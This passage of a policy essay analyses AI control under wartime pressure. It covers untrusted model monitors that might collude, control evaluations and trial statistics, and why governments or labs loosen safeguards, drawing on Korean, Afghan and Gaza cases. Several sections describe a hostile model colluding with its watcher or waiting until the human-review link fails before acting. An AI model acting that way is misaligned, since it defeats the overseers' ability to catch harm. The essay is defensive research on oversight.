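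Even a watcher that might collude has some use. According to Mookherjee, an owner can still profit from hiring a supervisor who is too risk-averse to accept a varying reward, because the supervisor will at least produce proof that helps the worker. An untrusted watcher may also point out ordinary errors, which neither model has a reason to hide. Its accusations are worth more than its silence if they come with evidence that people can check, such as the lines of code in a plan that would damage a hospital's network. Such a report deserves attention whatever the watcher's aims are, but a report that the plan is harmless should count for much less.

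A trial period without incident would not settle the matter either. Ortner and Chassang suggest that monitors may be honest at first because the people they watch have not yet discovered that bribery works. They also show that reports of crime can fall while crime rises, because corrupt monitors report less. A drop in warnings would therefore be as ambiguous here as with a trusted monitor.

### Fewer suppliers and merged systems

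War may make it harder to find an independent watcher. If four companies supply capable models, the government can have each model watched by one from any of the other three companies. If only two do, each model has one possible outside watcher, and if the government loses either company, it can only have the remaining model watched by copies of itself. The government could lose a company through an enemy attack on a data centre or a quarrel like the one that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

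A shortage of suppliers also makes pairings permanent. Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, and thought this might be one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. A ministry with several suppliers could change the watcher from time to time, but if it had only two, the same models would face each other every day and the watcher would tend to keep missing the same things.

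Pressure for speed has the same effect. Passing a plan from one company's system to another's takes time, so officers may ask for one system that writes the plan, checks it and sends it on. The request would be reasonable, because a single system is also easier to maintain and exposes military secrets to one company instead of two. But it would give the watcher and the watched shared records and a permanent connection, which the measures against collusion try to prevent.

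War can also raise the stakes, because a government in trouble is likely to give the model access to more systems. Suppose that wider access triples *R*, and that merging the systems raises λ from 0.6 to 0.9:

| Situation | *R* | λ | Smallest sufficient reward, λ*R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Wider access | 300 | 0.6 | 180 |
| Merged systems | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Wider access and merged systems | 300 | 0.9 | 270 |

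The effects of the two changes multiply, so the sufficient reward rises more than fourfold. A committee that approved wider access in March and the merger in June might consider each a modest step.

Washington has faced a mild form of this pressure in Asia. Pacific Affairs notes that Washington is now trying to link the allies it once dealt with separately, because it wants a common front against a stronger China. Doing so is less risky now that Rhee and Chiang are long dead and Washington no longer fears that its Asian allies will start a war. A government at war, by contrast, would be linking its models while it still distrusted them.

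The government already needs a second supplier to limit its dependence on the first. The second supplier's model would also provide an outside check on the first's, even if it is somewhat worse. The government should decide in advance which systems must stay separate. If it still ends up with one supplier, it should treat one copy's approval of another's work as weak evidence against deliberate harm, and either give the model less access or go back to a weaker trusted monitor.

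## Testing a restraint before relying on it

A ministry that gives its model less access, or goes back to a weaker monitor, still has to guess how well the remaining safeguards work. It can reduce that guesswork with a control evaluation, in which a red team repeatedly tries to get a harmful act past the safeguards and the ministry records how often it succeeds.

American commanders in Korea could not test an ally this way, because that would have meant staging a mutiny among the South Korean divisions that held much of the front. Instead, their staffs wrote plans for a South Korean defection and revised them as the situation changed.

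### Everready

Taylor (1953) wrote *Outline Plan Everready* in May, before the armistice, in case the UN Command lost operational control over the South Korean army. He distinguished three conditions: South Korean troops might stop responding to the Command's orders, the government and army might act on their own, or they might turn openly hostile to UN troops.

Each condition had its own tasks. If troops became unresponsive, American commanders would watch the South Korean government and army more closely, alert a reserve division to secure Seoul, and begin reducing supplies near the front. If the army acted on its own, they would move its units away from vital installations and disarm its security guards. If it turned hostile, UN troops and any South Korean units that were still dependable would prepare to withdraw in stages. Taylor added 16 measures that commanders could use as needed,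 from cutting off fuel and ammunition to proclaiming a military government in the UN's name. He counted on seven American divisions and one from the other UN countries.

Senior officials in Washington reviewed the plan at the end of May and, as Eddleman recorded in *Conference on the Current Difficulties with the ROK Government*, would not agree to a military government. They preferred to offer Rhee a defence treaty if he accepted the armistice and left his forces under the UN Command's operational control. Collins (1953), the army's chief of staff, cabled the refusal to General Mark Clark, Hull's predecessor as UN commander, but left him free to take other steps to protect his forces. Clark learned before any crisis that he could not count on one of his strongest measures. Ministers who plan to shut down their model in a crisis should find out that early whether anyone would authorise it.

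Having someone try to defeat a plan tests it better than reviewing it on paper. On 8 June Clark (1953) told the Joint Chiefs that he was preparing for the "remote possibility" of South Korea acting alone. Ten days later Rhee freed the prisoners of war. In another telegram that month, which the State Department later published, an American official admitted having "incomplete" knowledge of the Koreans who might form a more cooperative government, but was sure that dependable ones existed. A red team playing Rhee might have asked what would happen if he arrested those Koreans before they could form a government.

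The planners recorded their assumptions. Scott's *Revised plan Ever Ready* summarises the version that Hull tentatively approved in October 1953. One of its four assumptions was that UN forces would keep the positions and strength they had on 14 October. Anyone who later saw a division leave could tell that the plan needed to be reviewed.

### Annex A and the departing divisions

Annex A was the secret part of NSC 170/1, the policy Eisenhower approved that November, and it dealt with the possibility that Rhee would order an attack despite the American warnings. Lay, in *U.S. Policy toward Korea*, later circulated a revised version that set four tasks:

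- Get prompt warning of any decision by Rhee to attack.
- Prevent him from issuing the order, or stop it from reaching his commanders in the field.
- Make those commanders less likely to carry it out.
- Secretly encourage new leaders who would keep the armistice, and help them take power if Rhee attacked or was about to.

The last task depended heavily on American troops. The original wording provided for the UN Command to impose martial law, if necessary, to bring the new leaders to power. On 14 October 1954, with the withdrawals under way, Hull asked for a change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Changes to Operation Plan which Implements NSC 170/1* (1954) summarises his argument that the South Korean army was becoming less likely to support martial law loyally as American forces shrank. Hull proposed hiding the American role in helping the new leaders unless open support became necessary and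 was likely to be decisive.

He asked to change only this task, so the withdrawals had not made the whole annex unworkable. He had also rewritten the military plans that supported it. They now put protecting UN forces and keeping them out of the fighting ahead of blocking a South Korean attack. Hull thought the new plans would work as long as at least two American divisions stayed in Korea. Only two were due to stay, so the plans had no margin for another withdrawal.

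Three months earlier, the Operations Coordinating Board's *Review of NSC 170/1 (Korea)* (1954) had found the policy, including Annex A, still valid. But its working group had considered only whether the failed peace conference at Geneva had affected the policy. It had not considered the withdrawals, which Washington told South Korea about that same month and which mattered far more to whether Hull could carry out the annex.

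The Joint Chiefs accepted Hull's wording, and the revised annex went out on 18 February 1955. The last of the departing divisions were due to leave by about the end of 1954, so Hull probably spent some weeks under formal orders that he had already called unrealistic. Taylor had planned for eight divisions, but Hull would have three, one of them understrength. A ministry would be in a similar position if it tested its safeguards with 20 reviewers and then moved 12 of them to other work. It could not tell from the old result how the remaining 8 would cope.

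### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get a harmful act past the safeguards, and the safeguards stop every one. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 0.2 per cent if *p* is 2 per cent, 4.9 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and 74 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent.

The ministry can therefore put the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This means that a rate of 1 per cent or more would seldom produce a result this good. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 per cent, because that chance also depends on what the ministry had reason to believe before the test. After *n* clean trials, the 95 per cent limit is roughly 3/*n*.

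The trials also have to be independent. If the red team tried each of 30 ideas ten times with small changes, and each idea either always worked or never did, it would really have run only 30 trials. The limit would be nearly 10 per cent.

A rate of 1 per cent may sound low, but its meaning depends on how often the model tries. Take the model that performs 10,000 actions a day at the ordinary tempo and 50,000 in a fast-moving war, and assume that one action in 1,000 is a harmful attempt:

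| | Ordinary tempo | Five times the tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts a day | 10 | 50 |
| Harmful attempts in 30 days | 300 | 1,500 |
| Number expected to succeed at a 1% rate | 3 | 15 |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 95% | Almost certain |

The true rate might be far lower, and a model that made only one attempt in the month would have only a 1 per cent chance of success. But the ministry does not know how often the model would try. To keep the chance of any success in the wartime month to 5 per cent, it would need a rate of about 1 in 29,000, and showing this with the same confidence would take nearly 88,000 clean trials.

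A hostile model might also wait until the safeguards are weak. Suppose they always fail when the link to the human reviewers is down, which happens 0.5 per cent of the time. A red team that made its 300 attempts at random times would have a 22 per cent chance of missing this fault. A model that could detect when the link was down could wait and succeed at its first attempt. The red team should therefore look for the worst conditions instead of sampling typical ones. Its results will be harder to summarise in one statistic, but it will probably find more faults.

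Current models often suspect that they are being tested. This matters less in a control evaluation, because the red team supplies the hostile behaviour and the ministry measures whether the safeguards stop it.

### When a result expires

Even a well-designed test covers one model with certain tasks and permissions, checked by a certain number of people. In a war, most of this can change within weeks:

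- Officers give the model tasks that the red team never tried. A model that the ministry tested on defending networks may soon be planning attacks on them.
- Ministers widen its permissions, and mistakes that people could have reversed during the test become permanent.
- The company supplies a newer model, which may be more resourceful than the red team that played the old one.
- The enemy interferes by cutting communications, feeding the model false information or attacking the monitor.
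- The ministry has less time to retest, partly because it wants the red team's members for operations.

The last change makes the others worse. If five red teams can each make two serious attempts a day, 300 trials take 30 days. If the model's permissions change every fortnight, each test will be out of date before the ministry finishes it. The ministry could stop at 140 trials, but a clean run would support a limit no lower than about 2 per cent. It could also retest only what had changed. That is reasonable for a small change, such as a new report format, but riskier for a new model, because nobody can be sure which parts of the old result still apply.

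The ministry could at least make clear when an evaluation expires, as the Everready planners did by writing down the troop strength they assumed. Hull's condition was more useful because it set a minimum of two divisions, below which he no longer vouched for the plan. An evaluation report could name the model version, list its permissions and set a minimum number of reviewers. If the version or permissions changed, or the number of reviewers fell below the minimum, the model would go back to the last level of access that a current test supported. This would be unpopular in the middle of an offensive, but officers would know what they could still use.

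### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Somebody also has to run the tests, and a government that wants speed can cut the testers while leaving the rule in place. The Pentagon's recent decision to halve the staff of its testing-oversight office is a partial example. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give an independent view of whether new weapons work. The armed services run the tests, and the office evaluates their test plans and writes a separate assessment (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025).

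On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, and to lose its contractors within seven days. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

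Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. News reports at the time put the staff at about 94. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Former officials disagreed about how much harm the cut would do. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail". He suspected the motive was to field new systems quickly, and described the incentive as "No testers, no failures." Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but also found it burdensome, and thought scaling it back might make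 some sense. A former senior defence official told Defense One that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services still had their own testers. This official would have been more worried by lower testing standards.

Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported a less flattering explanation, that the order was partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system. Albon's sources were unnamed, so this is weaker evidence than the order itself.

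The office has since recovered a little. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that it had 45 civilian posts in January 2026, with 9 of the 10 former posts restored in cyber assessment but only 5 of 19 in land warfare. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the contract for managing it had stopped. The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024, although some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled.

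Congress responded by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. It also asked how the cuts had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline to reply, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore them and reverse the cuts. By the end of August, Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) had reported the removal, along with critics' warnings and the Pentagon's argument that the cuts would save money.

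Defense News noted that GAO found a greater risk of harm but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected. This is weak evidence in the Pentagon's favour, because an office with fewer testers will also document fewer faults.

The same thing could happen to a ministry's red team. If the ministry cut the team in the proportion that Hegseth first ordered for civilian posts, from 126 to 30, the team might run only 71 trials in the time it used to need for 300. If it found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 4 per cent instead of 1. Either way, the ministry could truthfully report that it had tested the safeguards and found no failures. It should also have to disclose the number of trials, at least to the officials who can overrule it, and someone other than the commander waiting for the model should control the red team's budget.

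### Whether to test the fallback

The full safeguards may be too slow in a war, so the ministry could decide in peacetime what it would fall back on. For example, it might hold only irreversible actions for review, and let the red team attack that arrangement too. Otherwise, tired officers may have to improvise a looser arrangement during a crisis, and nobody will know how often it fails. Testing in peacetime also leaves time to repair or reject the fallback.

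The objection is that testing a fallback makes it easier to adopt, because an officer who wants to skip reviews can say that experts have already examined the faster method. The Pentagon's approved faster route for developing weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition, gives this some support. The testing office's staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid certain tests, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on it. This does not prove that anyone chose the route to escape testing, but it does show that many projects using an approved shortcut can proceed without the testing office's oversight.

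In Korea, by contrast, the fallback did not cause Washington to loosen the restraint. Washington had announced the troop withdrawals in July 1954, before Hull sent in his revised plans in October. Without the revised plans, the withdrawals would probably still have gone ahead and left the remaining troops with a plan written for a larger force.

The choice depends on two effects that pull in opposite directions. Let *F* be the expected loss with the full safeguards, *I* the loss with an improvised fallback and *T* the loss with a tested one, counting the harm from delay in each. Let *x* be the chance that officers loosen the safeguards if no tested fallback exists, and *y* the chance if one does. As long as even the tested fallback is worse than the full safeguards, testing it reduces the total expected loss when

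*y*/*x* < (*I* − *F*)/(*T* − *F*).

If *F* is 2, *I* is 20 and *T* is 8, the right-hand side is 3, so testing is worthwhile unless it more than triples the chance that officers loosen the safeguards. If that chance is 30 per cent without testing, testing could raise it to nearly 90 per cent and still do more good than harm. If testing improved the fallback only slightly, so that *T* was 14, the right-hand side would be 1.5 and the chance could rise only to 45 per cent.

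The objection is therefore strongest where loosening is rare and the test would improve little. It weakens as loosening becomes more likely without a test. With a ratio of 3, if officers would loosen the safeguards more than a third of the time without a test, testing is worthwhile even if it makes loosening certain. Nobody can measure these chances accurately in advance, but a government that expects a long war has good reason to assume that *x* is high.

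The ministry can also try to keep *y* down by requiring consent from outside the chain of command before anyone uses the fallback, and by having that consent lapse after a few days. It could also put the red team's success rates on the request form. The officer asking for the change would then have to sign beneath both figures, for example 1 per cent against the full safeguards and 5 per cent against the fallback.

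## Why war leads a faction to loosen its safeguards, or tighten them

An officer who asks to use the weaker fallback will usually have a serious argument for it. The officer can say that the side that acts faster wins, that safeguards slow action, that the enemy has loosened its own safeguards or will, and that losing the war would be as bad as losing control of the AI. If all four claims are true, a government that keeps its safeguards has chosen to lose and is hardly any safer.

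### Four claims and their weak points

Speed wins some engagements. A valuable cyber operation may become useless within a day if the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits. But wars also depend on ammunition, allies and people's willingness to keep fighting, and a faster planner helps much less with these. An army that can carry out only two operations a week gains little from a model that plans fifty.

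Safeguards also slow work down, as with the ministry's overloaded reviewers, but the delay is smaller if people hold only irreversible actions for review. Working without safeguards can cause delays too, because somebody has to deal with the consequences if the model attacks the wrong network.

The claim that the enemy has loosened its safeguards is hard to check, because each side hides how it uses its models. The enemy also has reasons to fear its own model, and may be more cautious than its opponents assume. Even if the claim is true, it does not follow that the government should loosen its own safeguards.

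The argument for loosening safeguards in war depends largely on the claim that defeat is as bad as losing control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Yet most defeated states survive. West Germany was rearming with the consent of its former enemies within ten years of Germany's surrender. People might never recover from losing control of a capable model, and the enemy could suffer from it as well. This objection is weaker where the enemy intends to kill or expel the population, and officials in a war may sincerely believe that theirs does.

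### One choice worked through

Suppose a government values victory at 1, defeat at 0, and an AI catastrophe at −*D*. If *D* is 0, a catastrophe is no worse than defeat, which is the assumption behind the argument for loosening safeguards. If *D* is 1, a catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory.

Loosening the safeguards raises the chance of victory by 0.1, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.06. Victory counts only if there is no catastrophe. If the government has even odds of victory with full safeguards, its expected payoff is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01*D* if it keeps them and 0.94 × 0.6 − 0.06*D* if it loosens them.

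| Chance of victory with full safeguards | Value of keeping them | Value of loosening them | Loosens if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 − 0.01*D* | 0.564 − 0.06*D* | *D* < 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 − 0.01*D* | 0.188 − 0.06*D* | *D* < 1.78 |

The losing side will risk a worse catastrophe because it has less to lose. The extra 5 per cent risk of catastrophe can spoil a victory that a side would have won anyway. A side with even odds therefore gives up 0.025 of expected victory (5 per cent of 0.5), while a side with a 0.1 chance of winning gives up only 0.005. If *D* is 1.5, the losing side loosens its safeguards and the side with even odds keeps them, although both fear a catastrophe equally.

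The example also shows that the argument for loosening relies on a stronger claim than necessary. A government might loosen its safeguards even if it thought a catastrophe would be much worse than defeat, as long as *D* stayed below the limit. If *D* were 10, though, neither side would come close to loosening.

The size of the military gain matters more than the state of the war. If loosening safeguards raised the chance of victory by 0.2, the limit for the side with even odds would rise from 1.38 to 3.26. If it raised the chance by only 0.02, that side should keep its safeguards even if *D* were 0. An officer who asks for looser safeguards should therefore have to explain how much they would improve the chance of winning, and why.

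The enemy's behaviour changes the result only slightly. Suppose each side starts with a 0.5 chance of winning, and a side that loosens alone takes 0.1 from the other's chance. If the enemy loosens first, the government's chance falls to 0.4, and matching the enemy restores it to 0.5. Matching is worthwhile if *D* is below 1.48, compared with the original limit of 1.38.

If *D* is below 1.38 for both, each side does better by loosening its safeguards, whatever the other does. But once both have loosened, the odds are even again and each side runs a 6 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that description of the race to build advanced AI. In this example, it fits only some values of *D*. Between 1.38 and 1.48, each side would loosen only if the other did, so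 reliable evidence that the enemy had kept its safeguards would be enough to keep a side from loosening its own.

The enemy's recklessness is a reason to loosen safeguards only if it gives the enemy a military advantage, though officials may also argue that the enemy's model already endangers everyone. Suppose that model has a 20 per cent chance of ruining both sides, whatever the government does. The government's choice then matters only in the other 80 per cent of cases, so its expected gain and expected loss from loosening both shrink by a fifth, and the limit on *D* stays the same.

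### Leaders who gamble when they are losing

So far the example has treated the government as having a single interest, but a leader may have more to gain from a gamble than the country does. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analysed how voters can control a leader who knows more about a war than they do. Voters cannot tell whether a decision was wise when the leader made it, so they judge by the result. This discourages reckless wars, but it also encourages what Downs and Rocke called "gambling for resurrection", in which a leader who would lose office by ending a failing war keeps fighting it, even though well-informed voters would want to stop.

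A leader who will lose office after either a defeat or an AI catastrophe may treat the two as equally bad. For that leader *D* is 0, even if it is 10 for the country. Loosening safeguards would raise the leader's chance of staying in office from 49.5 to 56.4 per cent in a war with even odds, and from 9.9 to 18.8 per cent in a war that is going badly.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders can have a motive to gamble even when everyone is fully informed. In their model, a leader's chance of staying in office rises most steeply around a middling result. Suppose a leader needs at least half of what is in dispute to survive, and the war is heading for a settlement that gives the country 40 per cent. A gamble with equal chances of 10 and 70 per cent has the same average, but gives the leader an even chance of staying in power. A leader who is already safe would refuse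 the same gamble.

Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision to lift its limits on submarine warfare. Germany had begun unrestricted attacks on shipping in February 1915 and March 1916, but backed down both times after protests from neutral countries, above all the United States. By the end of 1916, German leaders thought they would probably lose a long war. According to Goemans and Fey, they also feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, because they had refused political reform and had nothing else to offer the population for its sacrifices.

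The chancellor, Bethmann, had opposed unrestricted attacks as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked him what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines. The army's leaders also knew the danger. On 8 January 1917, the day before the decision, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg summed up a meeting with the words "We count upon war with America". The attacks began on 1 February, and on 2 April President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

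Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's submarine campaign widened the range of possible outcomes without improving the average. This is hard to establish because the navy promised to weaken Britain before American help could arrive, and some of the decision-makers may have believed it. Goemans and Fey also chose the case because it was important and fitted their model, so it shows only that the mechanism can operate. Still, the threat of American intervention had held Germany back twice. It failed once the generals concluded that Germany would lose anyway, although the threat had not weakened. A faction that expected to lose could likewise drop a limit on an AI model even though the model was as dangerous as before.

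### Races in which nobody is losing

A side can cut its precautions even when it is not losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

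A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is the claim about defeat in the argument for loosening. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a *D* of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if it expected the others to choose sensibly too. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

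| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and in these cases more teams make it more dangerous. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a leader with a rival close behind takes the greatest risks. Good intelligence about an enemy's AI programme could therefore lead a government to loosen its safeguards, if it showed that the enemy had nearly caught up.

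War pushes *e* towards 1, so the model's forecast is gloomy, but it rests on some strong assumptions. The race has one finish and the winner takes everything, whereas a government in a long war makes many smaller decisions and can reverse some of them. The model also assumes that a team always gains by cutting safety, so it cannot represent a safeguard that barely slows a team down.

Later models give similar results for companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that great uncertainty should normally make investors wait, and treats the race between the United States and China as a contest to move first.

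### What people do when a rival moves first

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online as rival companies in a race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

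Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher maximum, and that players who liked risk more would play less safely, but the data supported neither prediction.

A further, unplanned analysis found that participants responded to their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of the participant playing unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Among players who had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among those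 who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The experiment therefore gives more support to the claim that people match a rival's risks than to the claim that losers take more risks. The players risked only small winnings of their own. Replacing the players with AI models would not be a simple way to get more data. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the game with language models and found that they recalled the rules well but were bad at tracking the state of play and calculating payoffs.

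Simulation games give participants more realistic roles but allow less control. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Players who represented companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it in private. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement.

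Many of the players already knew about AI safety, which makes the result striking. But the designers had built the game around a race, and players risked nothing by being reckless in its final minutes. The findings also rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games. The games are good evidence that informed people can talk themselves into racing, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often real governments would do so.

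Surveys have asked the public about a related choice, whether to build autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing such weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in support and 32 per cent opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that this closely matched how American defence officials describe competition with China. An older survey, cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), found a similar rise in support for military AI, from 30 to 45 per cent.

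Asking the same people two questions can suggest the answer the pollster expects, so experiments that give different people different information are more convincing. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, described one in which support for autonomous weapons rose when they seemed more necessary, though the participants were not a representative sample. *AI on the Battlefield?* reported an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans, in which people became more supportive when they learned that rivals were already developing the weapons. News that allies were developing them had the same effect, which fear of an enemy cannot easily explain. People may find a weapon more acceptable once others have it. The news did not change support for international limits, so people who want to match a rival may still welcome an agreement that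 restrains both.

Fear of AI does not reliably make people cautious either. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people may see dangerous technology as strategically necessary. Still, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of the survey's six uses in every country. These surveys measure opinions about acquiring weapons, not decisions to weaken a safeguard, but a government that cited the enemy as its reason for loosening safeguards could probably expect public sympathy.

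### Target review in Gaza

Reports from Gaza describe a human check that became much shorter during the war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man.

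According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. It then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence on each person. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that the army did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

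Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure can reduce a required independent examination to a formality. Six unnamed officers cannot establish how common the practice was, and the army has not published records that would settle it. If their account is right, the obvious motive was to save time, since reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 3,700 hours at six minutes each.

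The Lavender case concerns human review, since nobody has suggested that the system had aims of its own. It is relevant because a reviewer with 20 seconds would be no better at catching deliberate harm than at catching error. The sample check also resembles a tested fallback that went wrong. The army measured the error rate before it relaxed the review, as a careful ministry would, but then apparently treated the result as permission. The Palestinians who would die because of a mistake had no say in how long a review should take.

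### What AI companies' own rules allow

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out what protections they will apply as their models become more dangerous, so a supplier might insist on safeguards even if the government's officers did not. But some of these frameworks let the developer relax its protections if competitors are less careful.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, is looser. It presents its measures partly as recommendations for the whole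 industry, and states that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a more conditional one, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

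Such clauses are defensible, because a company that stopped alone might lose its influence over the industry and make nobody safer. But a clause that refers to the total risk in the world can lead to the same mistake as in the example of the enemy's reckless model. The danger from a competitor does not reduce the danger the company itself adds, unless the same people would have suffered the same harm anyway. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could also give all of them a reason to loosen their safeguards.

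War would make it harder to meet OpenAI's conditions for weakening its safeguards. The company could hardly confirm what safeguards an enemy's military model had, and a government might forbid it to announce that it had weakened its own. Companies often revise their frameworks, so ministers would need to write the safeguards they want into the contract instead of relying on whatever framework is in force when they sign.

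### Afghan soldiers and coalition troops

Commanders sometimes tighten protection during a war. In 2012, the American-led coalition in Afghanistan was training Afghan soldiers and police to take over the fighting by the end of 2014. Afghan soldiers and policemen, or men in their uniforms, repeatedly shot the foreign troops working beside them. These insider attacks killed more than 60 coalition troops that year, roughly one in seven coalition deaths.

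The coalition's commander, General John Allen, responded in several steps. Units posted armed "guardian angels" to watch over colleagues who were meeting or training Afghans, and in August Allen ordered troops to keep their weapons loaded even on their own bases. In September the coalition required a regional commander's approval for joint operations with Afghan units smaller than a battalion, where most daily contact took place. American special forces also suspended the training of about 1,000 Afghan Local Police recruits while they rechecked serving members.

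All this worked against the coalition's main aim, which depended on close cooperation and had a deadline. The September order, the strictest measure, did not last. By the end of the month, most units had resumed joint operations, although local commanders could still limit them. The attacks were not the only reason for the order, since the coalition also cited anger over an anti-Islamic film. Attacks fell sharply in 2013. The precautions probably helped, but by then fewer foreign troops were working closely with Afghans.

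Commanders could act without knowing the attackers' motives. Officials disagreed about how many attackers were working for the Taliban, and thought many had acted out of personal anger. A guardian angel protected against both kinds of attacker, just as limits on an AI model's access protect against misbehavior whatever its cause.

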